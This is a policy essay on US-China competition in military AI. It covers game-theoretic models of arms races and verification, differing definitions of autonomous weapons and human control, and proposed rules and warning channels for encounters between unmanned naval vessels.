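Even an aggressive government has a reason to sound peaceful, because it wants its rival to hold back. It therefore isn't obvious that talks alone can supply the missing confidence. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied this problem in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, using a model in which neither government knows the other's motives. A few governments will arm whatever happens. The most nervous of the others arm because they might be facing one of those few, the next most nervous arm because they might be facing one of these, and so on. Under some conditions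 an arms race becomes certain even though almost no government wanted one. If the governments can exchange messages before deciding whether to arm, the probability of a race can fall close to zero.

Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever their rival does, announce that they are hawks. This makes the rival more likely to arm, but they accept that risk because they want to know what it will do. Peaceful governments send a conciliatory message, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to exploit a trusting rival. A peaceful government that receives a conciliatory message can't tell which of these two kinds sent it, but it knows the sender isn't a fairly tough one. If real aggressors are rare, it can therefore risk not arming. Such talk achieves nothing if both governments would race whatever the other did.

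Baliga and Sjöström find that arms talks have a mixed record. Britain tried to avert a battleship race with Germany in 1912, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but the Germans took a hard line. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of respecting it. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the nuclear test ban in 1963.

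Suppose that T is above 3, so racing alone is better than mutual restraint. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, a government does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, and reassurance can't change that. Restraint can last only if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly and a government that cheats risks losing the benefits of future cooperation.

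Let p be the chance that a government detects its rival's cheating in the round when it happens. Let d be the weight each government gives the next round relative to the present one. If d = 0.9, a benefit in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now. Once either side detects cheating, both race in every later round.

A government that cheats for one round gains T − 3. If its rival catches it, it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The present value of losing 1 in each of those rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The cheat suffers this loss with probability p, so restraint is worthwhile when

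p × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − 3, or p ≥ (1 − d)(T − 3)/d.

With d = 0.9, the required chance of detection per round is 11% if T is 4 and 33% if T is 6. If T is 13, the formula gives 111%, so even perfect detection would not be enough.

The formula assumes that payoffs stay the same and that both governments know them. It also assumes that a government that misses cheating never discovers it later, and that there are no false alarms. If false alarms sometimes started a race between two honest governments, restraint would be worth less and p would have to be higher. It would also have to be higher if the injured side might forgive cheating.

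An unrelated crisis can also make restraint harder. Suppose each round carries a 10% risk that such a crisis ends restraint for good, whatever the two sides have done about their weapons. The weight on the next round then falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

| Payoff from racing alone (T) | Detection needed, no outside crisis | Detection needed, 10% crisis risk per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 23% |
| 6 | 33% | 70% |
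| 13 | Impossible | Impossible |

A working group in which the governments only explain their intentions could be enough when T is 2.5. When T is above 3, the group would also have to help each government find out what the other is doing, which is difficult when two drones may differ only in their software. Jervis suggests lowering the stakes by breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then check whether the other has cooperated before going further, and loses little if it has not.

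### How much racing alone might pay

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Peking University scholar Qi (2026) doubts that the security dilemma fully explains the competition. Qi agrees that both countries fear falling behind and that a new deployment by one presses the other to catch up. But Qi thinks the situation is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each government hopes AI will shift the present balance in its own favour, rather than merely wanting to preserve it.

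There is good evidence that leaders in both countries would put a high value on racing alone. The Department of War's stated goal is "military AI dominance", which is more than a country needs to feel safe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran.

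How large each government thinks the payoff from defecting (T) would be depends partly on which race it has in mind. According to a War on the Rocks article on checking AI agreements, a race for advanced AI might give the winner a lasting monopoly, which would make T very large and leave neither side much reason for restraint. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical and finds a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

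Winning an arms race in autonomous weapons would probably bring a smaller advantage than winning one in advanced AI generally. The hardware is cheap and easy to buy, as the drones in Ukraine show, so a country that gets ahead may have an advantage for a while but looks unlikely to gain a lasting monopoly. Large swarms that coordinate themselves are harder to copy, so an early lead there might be worth more. If the advantage from winning is smaller, a working group confined to autonomous weapons has an easier problem than negotiators seeking a general agreement on AI.

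### Washington's reasons to hold back

The Trump administration wants to stay ahead and dislikes rules that might slow it down. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* noted that the administration had not yet said whether it would continue AI talks with China. It has since agreed to them, but Trump's general view has changed little. During the Shenzhen summit, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, according to The Straits Times.

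The country in the lead also has to worry about giving its rival time to catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can close the gap. A limit that binds both sides equally could then help China more by slowing the United States. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports American concern that broad limits could strengthen China's position.

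American officials can reasonably suspect that a rival might negotiate for its own advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states enter arms talks to seek disarmament, stability or advantage, and that successful agreements, such as the US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences, have served several of these purposes at once. Holding talks is therefore weak evidence that either government has become more cooperative.

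Still, talks gain Beijing time only if Washington slows down during them, and the SI Dialogue does not require that. In 1935, Britain made the mistake of accepting a promise from Hitler when it could not properly assess his strength. An American delegation could discuss how each military tests its drones while the Pentagon kept buying them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends roughly this approach for civilian AI, with technical experts in government meeting regularly and neither side expected to trade concessions. The two sides would discuss limits later, once the exchanges had restored some trust.

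Former American officials argue that talks are useful even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue a matter of national "self-preservation". She says in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that it lets Americans see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it succeeds and fails. She adds that if America shut itself out, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

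The chance to learn about Chinese weaknesses is a persuasive reason for Washington to hold talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to send a delegation that will reveal nothing. Chinese delegates would presumably learn something about American weaknesses too. Both governments could therefore benefit, but each would have to believe that it was not giving away more than it received.

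### Why Beijing might prefer secrecy

A country that intends to comply with an arms agreement can still have reason to hide its weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. If Chinese officers explained how a swarm recovers from jamming, they might reassure the Americans that a lost signal would not cause an accident, but they would also help the Americans jam the swarm. The side that believes it is weaker has more to fear from disclosure because it has less strength in reserve if the other side exploits what it learns.

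Concealment can sometimes prevent a war. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) considers a small country that doesn't know whether a stronger rival is fearful or greedy. If it reveals that it has weapons of mass destruction, a fearful rival may attack to remove the danger. If it reveals that it has none, a greedy rival may attack because there is nothing to deter it. Under some conditions, the small country is safest if it does some work on the weapons and doesn't reveal whether it has them. Compulsory inspections would then make an attack more likely. The paper's example is Saddam Hussein, who concealed the weapons he had in the early 1990s and later concealed that he no longer had them.

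The model fits China only loosely, because China is not a small country and a US invasion over drones is unlikely. But it does show why a blanket demand for transparency could fail even with a government that doesn't plan to cheat. A Chinese general who is unsure whether US leaders are afraid or want to dominate might reasonably keep quiet about both China's strengths and its weaknesses.

Beijing also suspects that Washington would use an agreed pace of development to hold China back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Chinese officials worry that a slower pace would keep China in second place, while Americans worry that it would let China catch up. Both could be partly right, depending on what the agreement restricted.

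China also has reasons to take part. It warned in a 2021 position paper that military uses of AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and it already treats military AI as part of arms control. Yeni Safak reports that China's foreign ministry describes the new dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and as a contribution to fairer AI governance centred on the United Nations. Being treated as an equal in bilateral talks is presumably attractive in itself. That could help open a working group, though a government that came mainly for recognition might have little interest in discussing testing data.

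Both countries also worry about many of the same technical failures. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' reports on their models. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. The documents cover AI policy rather than military doctrine, and the researchers collected them in April 2024, before Trump returned to office. The overlap suggests that talks about unreliable systems are feasible, but it doesn't show that either military would share its test results.

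The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation on AI requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, but Xiao thinks that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. In the illustration above, self-interest is enough when cheating is easy to detect, because each side can hold back out of fear of losing the benefits. When detection is poor and the temptation to cheat is modest, restraint depends more on trust.

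### Taiwan and chip controls

Taiwan is the hardest case for the security dilemma, because the theory works best when both governments can accept the status quo, and Washington and Beijing disagree about what it is. The American National Defense Strategy of 2026 doesn't mention Taiwan and says that the United States does not want to dominate or humiliate China. According to War on the Rocks, it also calls for a strong "denial defense" along the first island chain, which runs from the Korean Peninsula to Southeast Asia. Masses of cheap autonomous weapons would suit such a defense, but American and Chinese planners can sincerely disagree about whether they are protection against an attack or a means of containing China.

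China has also suspended talks over Taiwan before. Beijing loses little by walking out if it gains little from the talks, and American officials know this, so they have less reason to rely on future meetings. In the illustration, an outside crisis of this kind raises the required chance of detection from 33% to 70% when T is 6. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US-China channels can last when meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both governments get something useful from them. They base this on the record of the military maritime talks.

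Chip controls are a separate problem because they give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that Washington wants stability. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said after the summit that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. American officials see the controls as protecting a lead, but Chinese officials are likely to raise them as a grievance at any meeting about AI.

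The dispute over chips need not prevent talks, however. Siddiqui and colleagues note that American restrictions on chips began under Trump in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. Both administrations still talked to China about AI. Many autonomous drones also need far less computing power than the disputed chips provide. A group limited to weapons would have a better reason than the SI Dialogue to leave chips to others.

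Domestic politics makes it hard for either side to go first. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* proposes that each government show it does not want conflict by taking unilateral steps that carry little political risk at home or that it already has reasons to take. The other side could then respond in kind. With autonomous weapons, one government might publish its rules for when a person must approve an attack. This would be more useful if the other government is arming out of fear than if it wants an advantage, in which case it can accept the gesture and keep building.

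### Confidence-building without arms control

Lonergan classes the arrangements of 2026 as confidence-building measures and explains why limits on AI are unlikely to follow soon. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and she sees little appetite among the great powers for new agreements. AI has civilian as well as military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have. Great powers are also likely to resist any constraint because AI's future military value is so uncertain. In the illustration, this means governments don't know how large T is and can't easily raise p.

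Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can design an enforceable agreement, and that today they do not seem to be. An article in War on the Rocks is more hopeful, finding from a wider range of cases that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

Rivals can still accept smaller measures when both want to avoid an accidental war. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline eventually led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2016 Barack Obama used the system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Lonergan finds this record somewhat encouraging. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic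 Stability* also presents confidence-building as an area where even the United States and China share interests.

The hotline is evidence about crisis stability, though, not about slowing an arms race. The Soviet Union went on expanding its nuclear arsenal for two decades after the hotline opened. A confidence-building measure on autonomous weapons could only indirectly reduce the pressure to build them, by making each side less afraid of what the other has. Lonergan also warns that such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A government that departs from the behaviour it led others to expect at least gives them a warning. Negotiators may also come to value the process more than its results.

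Writers disagree somewhat about whether "arms race" is the right name for what talks would slow. Lonergan puts the term in quotation marks, writing of fierce competition, "or even an 'arms race'". Qi is less hesitant and calls the AI race a new driver of military competition, but notes that China denies seeking an AI arms race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* questions whether the two countries are racing towards the same goal.

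Whether the competition is an arms race matters because reassurance works only on weapons that one country builds in response to the other. Some of the competition is of this kind, since American officials talk openly about beating China and Qi describes each side's deployments as pressure on the other. But armies also want autonomous drones to get round jamming, and both militaries have modernisation plans of their own. Arms makers may also press for more weapons, which Jervis thought would make restraint especially hard. Even a very successful working group would not remove these other reasons for building weapons.

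## Defining autonomous weapons and human control

A promise to limit autonomous weapons covers only the weapons that meet its definition. The United States and China have published different definitions, so the same drone can fall under one government's rules and outside the other's. A working group would have to agree on at least some terms before it could do much else. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue ran into this problem early. According to Brookings (2025), the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely each side could understand the other's views on critical questions.

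Mismatched definitions could also make an arms race worse. Suppose Beijing promised to restrain autonomous weapons and then fielded a swarm that it classed as something else. Washington would see this as cheating and might build faster in response, even though Beijing had kept its promise as it understood it.

### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China submitted a proposed classification to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva in August 2022. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) described the definition as the key to negotiating any practical control. China wanted to focus on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. A reconnaissance drone would raise no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it was, because its autonomy plays no part in killing.

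The paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
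- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", modelled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that lacked any one of them. For example, it would not cover a machine that found and attacked people by itself and that nobody could recall, if the machine attacked only soldiers. Even if the machine killed everyone it encountered, the ban would not cover it as long as its software never changed after launch.

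Critics make a strong case that almost no real weapon meets all five criteria. Armies have little use for a weapon that attacks their own side as readily as the enemy, and international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Engineers can avoid the third criterion by adding a stop command and the fifth by locking the software before launch. A government could also argue that a weapon does not meet the second criterion because the person who launches it takes part in its task. A ban this narrow would probably not cover any weapon that the United States, China or Russia is known to be building.

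The paper sets much stricter conditions for acceptable weapons. They must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the rules of war that protect civilians. This leaves a wide gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. For example, if nobody can suspend the swarm shown on Chinese state television once jamming cuts it off, it fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, but it would count as unacceptable only if it also killed indiscriminately and learned in unexpected ways. China did not say what rules should apply to weapons in the gap, and it would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable ones.

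Still, China admitted that the criteria for autonomy and evolution needed more work. It also supported exchanges between countries through case studies and scenario workshops, which is roughly how a working group would work.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, needs no "further intervention by an operator" to select and attack targets. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. The definition is therefore far broader than China's unacceptable category, but the directive does not ban any weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",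 according to Breaking Defense (2023).

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the details to the weapon. If the operator selects only a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Judgment also differs from control, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, and then have no contact with it. After release, the directive requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

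Most new US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. By the second review, the weapon must have undergone realistic tests, and its developers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram it if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

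Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is a serious internal check, but Chinese officials could reasonably give it little weight as an assurance, since the department can change or waive its own policy.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump told the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one privately. A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened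 testing or reduced human judgment. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor and correct it, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption. An American delegation would find it hard to explain a standard while the Pentagon is rewriting it.

### The wording in Geneva

The GGE has tried to describe lethal autonomous weapons in terms that every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could accept. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group accepted this provisionally, with nothing final until everything was agreed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further version from June 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September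 4, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister put the number of states at 128.

States have disagreed for years over the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues report that China, Russia, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to remove it, arguing that death is an effect of how someone uses a weapon rather than a feature of the weapon, and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The chair offered a compromise, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, in which "lethal" would mean able to kill a person, and a weapon would still count if someone used it in a way that killed nobody.

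The United States and China are on the same side of this dispute, so a bilateral group could probably settle it quickly. The American position is a little odd, though, because the Pentagon's own directive also covers non-lethal force.

States also disagree about whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The Pentagon's directive fits the British view, since it defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. According to Bruun and colleagues, these technical arguments reflect a deeper disagreement about how many weapons a future agreement should cover.

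The chair proposed describing the human role as "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked including both "control" and "judgment", and most agreed that the amount of control needed depends on the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said humanitarian law already implies such control, while the United States called it useful guidance that the law does not require. India and Israel worried that the phrase might require human control at every stage from design to use.

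The September 2026 consensus did not end this argument. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the final report's references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Other governments can accept the same report while believing it requires more.

### Five weapons under three definitions

The table applies each wording to five kinds of weapon. It assumes that the ship's crew can switch off its defences, that an operator chose the drone's target before the link failed, and that none of the systems learns after launch. The classifications are interpretations, not official rulings.

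| System | China's "unacceptable" category | US directive | GGE wording of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Outside | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Probably inside |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Outside | Autonomous if it may attack any radar of a certain type | Probably inside |
| Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | Outside | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
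| Swarm that assigns its own targets | Outside | Semi-autonomous within a formation that an operator chose, otherwise autonomous | Probably inside |
| Targeting aid with a human approver | Outside | Not an autonomous weapon | Outside |

None of the five is unacceptable in China's sense, because a weapon must meet all the criteria, including learning, and none of the five learns. Adding software that learns would not change much. The swarm, for example, would still have to attack regardless of target and be impossible to stop.

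The ship's defence system shows how broad the other two definitions are. It picks out incoming missiles and fires at them faster than a sailor could decide to, so it is autonomous in the American sense, yet few people want to ban it. In its paper, China asks the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones and defensive weapons from offensive ones, but does not say how. Beijing could therefore argue that the ship's system is not an autonomous weapon.

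A loitering munition circles over an area until it detects a target. If an operator sends it to attack one known radar, the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous. If it may attack whichever radar switches on first, it is autonomous and needs senior review, even though the hardware could be identical. A government that wanted to read the GGE's wording narrowly might also argue that the munition only matches a radio signal and does not "identify" anything.

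The drone that loses its link does not meet the definition in any column. Nobody can stop it during the final approach, so it would probably fail China's test for an acceptable weapon. If its software could switch to attacking a different vehicle after the link failed, it would count as autonomous under the American definition and probably under the GGE's too.

The swarm may fall into different categories under the American and GGE wording. Suppose an operator selects a formation of twenty tanks and the drones decide among themselves which tank each will hit. Under the directive, a person has selected a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The GGE's wording refers to selecting "a target" and has no provision for groups, so a diplomat could reasonably say that the software selects all twenty.

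Targeting aids don't count as autonomous weapons because a person makes the decision, but the quality of that decision varies. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* argues that just approving an AI's suggestions is not enough, especially when lives are at stake. Software could also take over the approval later. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the American definition to any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator, even if it runs in a command post rather than inside a drone. They want to help the United States fight better with such software, not to restrict its use. Their definition would still be useful for arms control, because otherwise a government could move the decision out of the weapon and say that the weapon was no longer autonomous.

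### What would count as a "major military action"

In one of Scott Bessent's accounts of the Shenzhen understanding, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither government has said publicly what counts as a major action.

The swarm is the most likely of the five to qualify as a major action. An attack by hundreds of drones on a landing fleet would qualify by almost any standard, but an attack by a dozen on supply trucks would not. The radar-hunting munition's strikes are usually minor, but destroying an early-warning radar on the other country's mainland could look like the start of a much larger attack. Whether the drone that has lost its link qualifies also depends on its target, since hitting a crewed warship matters far more than hitting a truck. The ship's missile defence would seldom qualify unless it shot down an aircraft with people aboard.

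Bessent's phrase covers only actions that are both large and autonomous, and many of the most worrying uses of military AI may be only one of these. For example, a targeting aid could help plan the largest campaign of a war, but because a person approves each target, a government could say that the AI was not autonomous and that the rule did not apply.

Commanders also need to know in advance whether the rule applies. A swarm sent to attack patrol boats might find a destroyer and turn a small action into a large one. A working group could avoid this problem by listing the actions that always need human approval, such as attacks on the other side's territory, its crewed ships or its early-warning radars. A limit on the number of drones per swarm would be simpler but easier to evade, because a commander facing a limit of 100 could launch several swarms of 99.

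### Two glossaries and one disputed phrase

American and Chinese experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have already done some of this work unofficially. They published separate companion glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), appeared on August 30, 2024, and gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. It draws on government publications where possible, but its definitions do not bind Washington.

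Writing two glossaries is easier than agreeing on one and leaves real differences visible. The American glossary defines strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force against the other. This is much narrower than the meaning the two governments gave the phrase at their Beijing summit. The glossary also counts an action as escalation if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A working group could borrow this test and call an attack "major" if the other side would see it as crossing such a threshold. Each government would then have to reveal some of its thresholds, which it might prefer to keep vague.

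The American glossary repeats the directive's definition of autonomous weapons word for word. It also defines "meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the directive. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) says that the Americans lack this concept, which is a fair description of official policy but not of the glossary. The definition comes from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, and has three parts:

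- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful;
- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control it effectively.

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to the Modern War Institute, and experts still disagree about how much control is enough. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, called for the United States and China to define the phrase together. His proposal appeared alongside one by Melanie Sisson in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times reports that he wants to prevent the two countries from using the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

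This could easily happen with the radar-hunting munition. An American officer might say that the operator made an informed decision by launching it into an area where only enemy radars were operating. A Chinese officer who applied the 2022 paper would ask whether anyone could suspend the attack. If jamming had cut the link, the munition would pass the American test but fail the Chinese one. Each government could also switch to the other's test when that suited its own weapons.

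The American glossary's definition would not resolve this, because it does not specify whether the operator must decide on each attack or only on the launch. A joint definition would have to specify whether a person must choose each target or only an area and a type of target, how long a weapon may operate without contact, and, for a targeting aid, how much time and information the approver must have. Even if officials disagreed on all of these points, they could still learn exactly what the other side permits.

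### Whether definitions delay limits

The Geneva talks give impatient governments good reason to distrust negotiations over definitions. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) found in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that more than a decade of discussion had brought limited progress, with states still divided over definitions. After states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on an instrument, Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A government that wants no limits can also delay them by repeatedly asking for a better definition.

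However, skipping the definitions would not remove the disagreement behind them. If Bruun and colleagues are right, states argue about "lethal" and "identify" because they disagree about which weapons to restrict. That disagreement would return when someone had to decide whether a particular drone broke the rules. By then the drone might be in service, and each government would have a stronger reason to interpret the rules in its own favor.

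States can also agree on principles without a definition, as the GGE did in 2019 when it adopted eleven, according to Blanchard and Goussac. Such principles can help set expectations, but they do not specify which weapons a military should give up. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, since either government could field a large autonomous swarm and claim to have honored it.

The reply that undefined limits permit anything is therefore convincing for bans and caps, but less so for simpler measures. Two navies could promise to warn each other about exercises with any unmanned vessel, however autonomous, without defining autonomy. A working group could start with measures like this while it worked on definitions for stricter ones.

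A working group could also start with a narrower definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes one based on how systems behave, limited to weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This would probably exclude many older missile defences and let negotiators concentrate on the newer risks. Officials could also classify real examples before agreeing on a definition. By going through the five systems above, they would learn within a few meetings whether they disagreed about the swarm, the lost link or the human approver.

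The United States and China could quickly agree on a poor definition. Both prefer a narrow scope in Geneva, and they might accept a definition because it left their own programmes alone. China's five criteria would be an easy basis for such a deal. Before accepting any definition, negotiators should be able to name at least one weapon it would cover that either side is building or testing.

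## Encounters between unmanned systems and warnings after accidents

American and Chinese warships often meet in the western Pacific, and both countries plan to send large numbers of unmanned vessels and aircraft into the same waters. A working group could write rules for how these craft behave when they meet, and arrange for each side to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Neither task requires an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. But the existing US-China rules for encounters at sea appear to leave out uncrewed vessels, and the two governments have disclosed very little about how the AI warning channel they announced in September 2026 would work.

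### How an accident could escalate

Few major wars have started by accident. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the retired submarine officer Thomas Shugart, describes the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964 as perhaps the best example of a misperception leading to a major war. Bad weather and false radar returns convinced Americans that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking. There appears to have been no attack, but the mistake helped bring the United States directly into the Vietnam War. It was not the only cause, since the defense secretary wanted deeper involvement and seems to have lied to Congress about the incident.

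Shugart thinks the risk between the United States and China is higher than this history suggests. An incident would most likely happen near China, in waters that Beijing claims and Washington considers international, so each would blame the other. Missiles also favour whoever attacks first. A smaller navy that fires a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes, so a commander who suspects an attack is coming has a reason not to wait for proof.

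Autonomy makes it harder to stop an incident and to find out what happened. If jamming cuts a vessel's link, its commanders can't call it back, even if their leaders have agreed to a ceasefire. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty because news of it travelled slowly. They add that if an autonomous system fires, the other side may not know whether any human intended it to. Similar doubts arise because soldiers sometimes act without orders, but an autonomous system may attack when nobody meant it to.

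A government that loses a drone has no crew deaths to retaliate for. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. The drone was lost, but neither country fired on the other in response. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes a paradox in which countries attack each other's machines more often because they expect no serious consequences, and so have less need to attack each other's people. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* argues that drones change how governments signal to each other in a conflict.

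The paradox is reassuring only when no people are involved. Shugart expects unmanned craft to meet crewed ships and aircraft at least as often as they meet each other, and a software error during an encounter with a crewed craft could kill someone.

### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose two armed unmanned vessels, one American and one Chinese, are patrolling near the Spratly Islands, parts of which China and the Philippines both claim. A US carrier group and several Chinese destroyers are within missile range of each other.

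1. **The vessels approach.** The American operator, working by remote control, calls the Chinese vessel by radio. Nobody is aboard to answer, and the vessel may not be able to use the normal frequencies. An agreed frequency would put the call through to the Chinese operator. A minimum distance would give both operators time to turn away.
2. **The American vessel loses its link.** Its software keeps it on course, so the Chinese operator can't see that anything has changed. A message from the Americans would help here. So would an agreed procedure in which a vessel that loses contact slows down, shows a particular light and holds its fire.
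3. **They collide, or one fires.** The Chinese operator steers closer to push the American vessel out of what he considers Chinese waters. The American vessel holds its course, because its programmers assumed that the other vessel would give way. They collide. In a worse version, the Chinese vessel's software classifies the approach as an attack and fires. A rule that unmanned vessels shoot only in reply to a shot would prevent this, provided both navies agree that a collision doesn't count as one.
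4. **Nearby commanders react.** The carrier group's commander and the senior Chinese captain each see a vessel disappear from their screens, and each has to consider whether missiles will follow. A call between them would probably do more good in the next few minutes than one between their presidents.
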